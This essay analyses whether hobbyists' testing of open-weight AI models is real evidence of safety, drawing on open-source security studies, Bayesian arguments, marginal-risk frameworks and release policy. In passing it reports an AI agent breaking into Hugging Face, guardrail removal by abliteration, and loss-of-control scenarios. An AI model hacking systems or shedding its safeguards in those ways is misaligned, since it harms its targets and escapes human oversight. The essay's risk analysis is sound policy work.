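The belief that a crowd will find a model's flaws comes largely from open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator. Software developers have had decades to test the idea.

Heartbleed, a flaw in open-source code, affected about 18% of the world's secure websites. It went unnoticed for two years although anyone could have read the code, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, Schneier recalls warning in 1999 that publishing code doesn't mean anyone will examine it for security flaws. He also cites GitHub research that found vulnerabilities in the software libraries it studied went undetected for four years on average.

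Such delays matter because d depends on how long people have been looking. If people found flaws at a steady rate, with an average delay of four years, they would find only about 12% of them in the first six months. Open-weight models improve so fast that many hobbyists will have moved on to a newer one by then.

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's Law statistically in a 2009 study of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a known vulnerability than files changed by fewer, according to the abstract in RIT's *Publications*, a list of Meneely's papers. In 2010 they extended the work to the PHP programming language and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. In all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable.

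This evidence is too weak to refute Linus's Law. Meneely reports in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* that vulnerable files in the Linux kernel had also gone through more changes, 14.2 on average against 4.0 for the others. Frequent changes may bring both more developers and more mistakes to a file. The studies could count only known vulnerabilities, so some files may have looked worse because more people had examined them. The studies also counted people who changed the code, who can introduce flaws as well as find them, whereas a hobbyist who tests a model doesn't make the original more dangerous.

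A 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, is a closer comparison because Meneely and his colleagues counted reviewers. They examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. This doesn't prove that extra reviewers do harm, because developers may ask more people to review difficult code. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on fixing vulnerabilities.

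Another study of Chromium, by Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, compared 374,686 ordinary bugs with 703 vulnerabilities. The two were only weakly related, and the files with the highest concentration of bugs did not have the highest concentration of vulnerabilities. A crowd can therefore be good at finding everyday faults without finding the dangerous ones. Similarly, hobbyists may expose an inflated benchmark score or a model that repeats itself without finding a dangerous capability. They are also at a disadvantage because programmers can read the code they are checking, but nobody can read a model's weights and see what it knows about pathogens.

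### Some of the crowd are experts

The best reply is that a crowd doesn't need to be expert on average. In the longer version of his law, Raymond claims only that the fix will be "obvious to someone". A forum with 100,000 members probably includes some microbiologists and professional hackers, and one of them would be enough.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) provides good evidence for this view. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne that paid outsiders for finding security flaws. A programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many flaws, and no single researcher found most of the flaws in a programme. They conclude that each newcomer brings a different combination of skills and can find flaws that others miss.

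In their results, most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch, and existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened, which suggests that researchers moved on to easier finds. Hobbyists may do the same whenever a new model comes out. The participants were looking for security flaws, could usually show that a flaw was real, and got paid for reporting it, so each of the three factors in d was unusually high.

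We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much evidence a few experts might add in biology. Suppose a crowd of 100,000 includes ten suitable specialists. Each has a 20% chance of testing the model for the hazard, a 90% chance of recognising it and a 30% chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one report is about 43%, and silence lowers the probability of a hazard from 20% to 12.5%. That is a much bigger change than in the original biology case, so the reply is a strong one.

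But the specialists may not decide independently whether to report. If they all follow the same professional norm, and there is a 30% chance that the norm favours publishing, the probability of danger after silence is 15.6%. If they were all certain to publish, it would be 3.3%. Once a crowd includes enough experts, the main weakness of silence as evidence is that they may not report what they find. In biology, the people best able to recognise a dangerous answer may also be the most reluctant to publish it.

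The reply is stronger for hacking. Many people with security skills already use open-weight models, they can test an exploit on their own machines, and their profession has a long tradition of publishing flaws. A long silence about a popular model's hacking ability would be some evidence that the ability was modest. For autonomous action, silence about one model is hard to interpret, because people who report misbehaving agents seldom name the model.

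### Why a report can count when silence doesn't

Bayes' rule explains why it can be right to take a hobbyist's alarming report seriously while giving little weight to the lack of such reports. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* points out that the probability of a claim before looking must be a weighted average of what it would be after finding evidence and after finding none. If a report would raise the probability, silence must lower it, but the two changes needn't be the same size.

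In the original biology case, the chance of a report is 20% × 0.006, or 0.12%. If there are no false alarms, a report would raise the probability of a hazard from 20% to 100%, while silence would lower it to 19.9%. The average over both outcomes must stay at 20%, so silence can lower the probability only slightly when a report is this unlikely. The essay compares such cases to gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that failing to find one is very weak evidence that a species never existed, while finding one proves that it did.

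False alarms weaken reports of danger as evidence unless someone competent checks them. Suppose that 5% of models, dangerous and safe alike, attract an alarming claim about biology from someone who can't judge the model's answer. An unchecked report would then raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only about 22%. If specialists checked every report, and a false one survived for only one model in 10,000, a confirmed report would raise the probability to about 94%. A screenshot of a frightening answer is therefore little better as evidence than silence until someone qualified has examined it.

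### The absence of known attacks

People sometimes argue for open release by pointing to a different kind of silence. As of late 2026, no publicly known biological attack has killed large numbers of people with the help of an open-weight model. There are known cases of hacking with AI, but the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was running on closed models.

A lack of test findings is weak evidence that a model is safe, because hobbyists can overlook a dangerous capability or keep quiet about it. A lack of attacks is also weak evidence, mainly because an attack requires much more than a capable model, so a dangerous model could be available for years before anyone succeeded with it. The public would almost certainly hear about a mass-casualty attack, but investigators might not discover that the attacker had used a model, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computer. A failed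 attempt might leave no public record.

The absence of attacks is still good evidence against the most extreme claims. Meta released LLaMA in early 2023, so the record covers nearly four years. Suppose we start by giving a 20% probability to each of three claims about how likely open-weight models are to cause a known mass-casualty biological attack in any one year. As before, these numbers are only illustrative.

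| Claimed chance of an attack each year | Chance of four years without one | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 66% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 92% | 18.7% |

Four years without an attack would nearly rule out the first claim but hardly affect the third, even though the 2% annual chance of mass deaths it describes would be a very serious risk. The absence of attacks also depends on every other obstacle an attacker faces, so it is evidence about how often attacks happen rather than about the knowledge a model contains.

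Even these figures are optimistic, because they weight all four years equally. The models people could download in 2023 were far weaker than today's, so their harmless record is poor evidence about today's models. Kimi K3 came out only in July 2026, so the record for models that capable is a few months long.

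## Does the mismatch weaken the case for open release, or the case for restriction?

The mismatch removes one argument for open release, that so many outsiders test a model that its dangers would have come to light. It doesn't add an argument for restriction. How much it weakens the case for open release depends on how much that case relied on outside testing.

### What the advocates say

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made the plainest version of the claim about scrutiny in its 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures. The statement's central line is that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". The statement supports this only by appealing to past experience.

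Bruce Schneier signed Mozilla's statement, despite his earlier warning about open-source code. At least nine other signatories soon helped write a more careful version, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In it, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say that published weights make some kinds of outside evaluation possible but don't guarantee that anyone will do it, which is close to the mismatch objection.

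Mozilla still makes the safety argument. Its president, Mark Surman, wrote in *Mozilla President* (2026) that anyone can inspect open-source AI, and that this transparency can make it safe. But the strategy in Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* (January 2026) rests mainly on cost, control, and letting countries and communities run their own systems.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has changed his position on open release twice. In 2024 he wrote that open-source AI would make the world "more prosperous and safer", according to TIME. A year later he said that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In August 2026 he announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models.

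*The Future is for Everyone*, his Meta essay of that month, argues that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws, harden it and upgrade to the latest version. Upgrades don't help against attackers who keep the old model, but much of his argument is instead that people with capable models can use them to secure everything else. Hobbyists' choice of test questions has little bearing on that benefit.

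Two other passages in the Meta essay are easier to challenge. Zuckerberg expects that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal AI agents, developers will have worked out how to align them with individuals' interests. Users would notice an agent that worked against them, but a user planning an attack would have no reason to report an agent that helped. Zuckerberg also calls for "additional humility" about biology because there are few precedents, and says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. That adjustment would come too late for any model whose weights had already been released.

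Neither Zuckerberg's main argument for openness nor Anthony Aguirre's main argument against it depends on what hobbyists test. Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that fights Meta's business model, agrees with him about that. Aguirre, of the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to facilitate a pause on advanced AI. In his reply to Zuckerberg, reported by Fortune (2026), he cites incidents in which AI models hacked other companies, and doubts that anyone could control something far more capable.

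### Arguments that survive

Researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model and to test how it behaves after someone has altered it. The FAR.AI team couldn't have measured what abliteration does to dangerous knowledge without the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which stops others from repeating earlier experiments. The mismatch objection hardly applies to this kind of scrutiny, because trained people choose a hazard and measure it.

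The privacy argument for open release also holds, because a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to another company. Governments also have an interest in independence. Surman points to the alarm abroad when the US government suspended access to Mythos, an AI model that people in other countries relied on.

The competition argument is sound but limited. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and a company that builds on the published weights avoids that cost. But they doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips.

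Not all of these arguments require unrestricted downloads. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that staged release, access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users keep many of the benefits, including outside scrutiny, with less risk. Scrutiny is therefore a weak reason to give everyone the weights. A developer could get much of the expert testing by giving the weights only to experts, although it would then choose who tests its model. Privacy and independence are better reasons, because they require copies that users control.

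### Low marginal risk

The other surviving argument is that a release may add little to the risks people already face. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for checking this for any one kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond that.
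5. Assess how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but on its own it doesn't show that open models increase the risk. In biology, for example, one study had found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, but the same information was on the internet.

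A February 2024 paper rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. The rating assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. An open model has since completed a whole attack on a simulated company network, so the rating shouldn't be applied to current models.

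Critics mostly attack the choice of baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models or the company's own. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no baseline for comparison.

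*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases only against earlier open releases. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total risk would rise by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that one company lowering its safeguards could lead many others to do the same.

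The post *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. As an extreme example, suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2%, and without any one of the developers it would still be 96%, so each could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

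So low marginal risk is a good argument only if the developer names its baseline and also measures risk against a fixed one, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses for biology. Even then, it doesn't settle whether to release the model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over.

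### The harm that has already happened

Perhaps hobbyists have the better priorities, and the people who worry about pathogens are neglecting harm that is already happening. The best evidence for this view is Kapoor and colleagues' second worked example, which concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent.

Such images are older than generative AI. People made them with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open image models made the problem worse because users can train them to depict a particular person and then share the result with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and several incidents with identifiable harm. They also cite concern that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police.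 The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps has applied since December 2026.

This harm appears on none of the lists of catastrophic risks, even though the evidence that open weights have added to it is stronger than anything comparable for biology. That is a fair criticism of the lists, but it doesn't vindicate the hobbyists' tests. Their leaderboards measure whether a language model will write an explicit scene, usually about invented adults, which can't protect the victims of this harm, who are real people depicted by image models.

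The episode also shows the risk of relying on discovery after release. Victims and journalists did expose the problem, but Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep misusing the models already in circulation, whatever safeguards later models have. They think it is more practical to act against models tailored to make these images and against the distribution of the images.

Parts of the threat models can fairly be called "speculative". The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. Zuckerberg observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. Hacking is no longer speculative after July's break-in at Hugging Face, though that involved closed models.

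In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur. These are better than a vague warning because they could turn out to be wrong. But predictions about the form of an attack are hard to check until one has happened, so they can't do much to settle how likely an attack is.

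### Whom restriction delays

Withholding a model mostly delays access to it, and the people delayed may not be the intended ones. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The analysis includes sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or use a rival's model; opportunistic attackers, who need easy public access; and defenders scattered across many organisations.

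If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random wait. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one stays constant over time. With a rate of λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the withheld model is worth q to a group, then immediate release adds this much to the group's expected capability at time t:

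q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits for a substitute are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. Release therefore helps the defenders more if the model is equally useful to both, but it can help the attackers more if the model is much more useful for attack. Opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any other route, gain nearly the full q.

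During the Hugging Face break-in, staff turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. The incident shows why defenders might want open models, but it doesn't establish how often such refusals delay them.

Commey then adds other benefits, misuse, and a one-time loss for irreversible releases, and compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
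|---|---|
| Open weights with guardrails | 43.6% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Under wider ranges, open weights with guardrails did best in 33.4% of combinations and controlled access did best in 32.3%.

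Users affect the model's result through the value of having many independent defenders. The share for open weights with guardrails rises from 26.8% when that value is in its lowest quarter to 60.4% when it is in its highest. Commey points out that extra users add protection only when they deploy it. Finding and fixing a flaw in widely used software therefore adds some protection, but counting refusals doesn't. The mismatch can weaken the case for open release here, but only slightly, because software maintainers and organisations do most of this work.

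Early access also has to last long enough for defenders to finish deploying protection before the public release, and they must finish before attackers find a substitute. On Commey's baseline figures, defenders would meet both deadlines about 9% of the time with a two-week window, the same length as Z.ai's delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. With the 1.72-year window that comes out best in the model, they would do so about 72% of the time.

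The model is least helpful for catastrophes, because users have to supply their own figure for the harm an irreversible disaster would do. Its practical examples also come from cybersecurity, where thousands of organisations can install a patch within days. Biology has no equivalent, so defenders there would probably gain less from early access.

### Who has to prove what

A developer can release a model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out, so waiting has value whenever more testing might change the decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a serious hazard, and another month of testing would reveal half of such hazards. Waiting then has a 0.5% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would exceed 200 times the benefit of releasing a month earlier. A model that might help a novice start an epidemic could easily meet that condition,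 but a small model much like dozens of others won't.

Delay also carries risks. Zuckerberg argues that holding back American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to keep powerful models for themselves. Commey acknowledges that controlled access could also lead to permanent losses, for instance if a government captures the provider. These are reasons to limit a delay, and they grow stronger the longer it lasts.

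It still makes the most sense for the developer to produce the evidence. It has the model before anyone else, knows what went into the training data, and can test a version that doesn't refuse requests. It may also gain from a release while other people are harmed by misuse. But requiring developers to prove a model safe would amount to a ban on open release, because no existing test can prove that.

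Tse and colleagues propose a workable middle course, in which more capable models must be tested more thoroughly before release. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those level with them would get standardised tests, and those well below would get lighter checks. They consider testing under hostile retraining necessary before any open release of a frontier model. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in rules that permit such releases, but the framework would require far more than Z.ai published with GLM-5.2.

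The lack of hobbyist reports about pathogens doesn't show whether a model is safe or dangerous, so neither a developer nor a government can rely on it to justify releasing or blocking the model. A government that wants to block a release needs test results or a well-supported threat model.

### What to credit to the crowd

Tse and colleagues suggest that the community's threat-spotting may eventually justify openly releasing more capable models. That is reasonable only for hazards the community has shown it can spot. They leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A decision-maker therefore shouldn't assume that the community has tested for it.

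Hobbyists could also start testing a model before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online for eleven days first, which is long enough for outsiders to find a weak guardrail but probably not a subtle flaw.

The table gives a reasonable amount of credit for each hazard.

| Hazard | A hobbyist's report | Silence | What to get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of guardrails | Strong evidence, and easy for others to repeat | Some evidence that the guardrails are sturdy, if many people have tried to remove them | Tests of what the model can do without refusals |
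| Sexual images of real people | Strong evidence once someone confirms the source of the images | Weak, because people can make and share them privately | Reports from victims and from the sites that host the images |
| Cyberattack | Strong evidence if others can repeat the attack on a test machine | Modest evidence, after months of use by people with security skills | Standard hacking tests before release, compared with earlier models |
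| Biology | A reason to call in specialists, and little more until they confirm it | Almost none | Expert tests, and trials that compare people with and without the model |
| Autonomous action | A useful lead if it names the model and includes full records | Almost none about any particular model | Repeated trials that change only the model |
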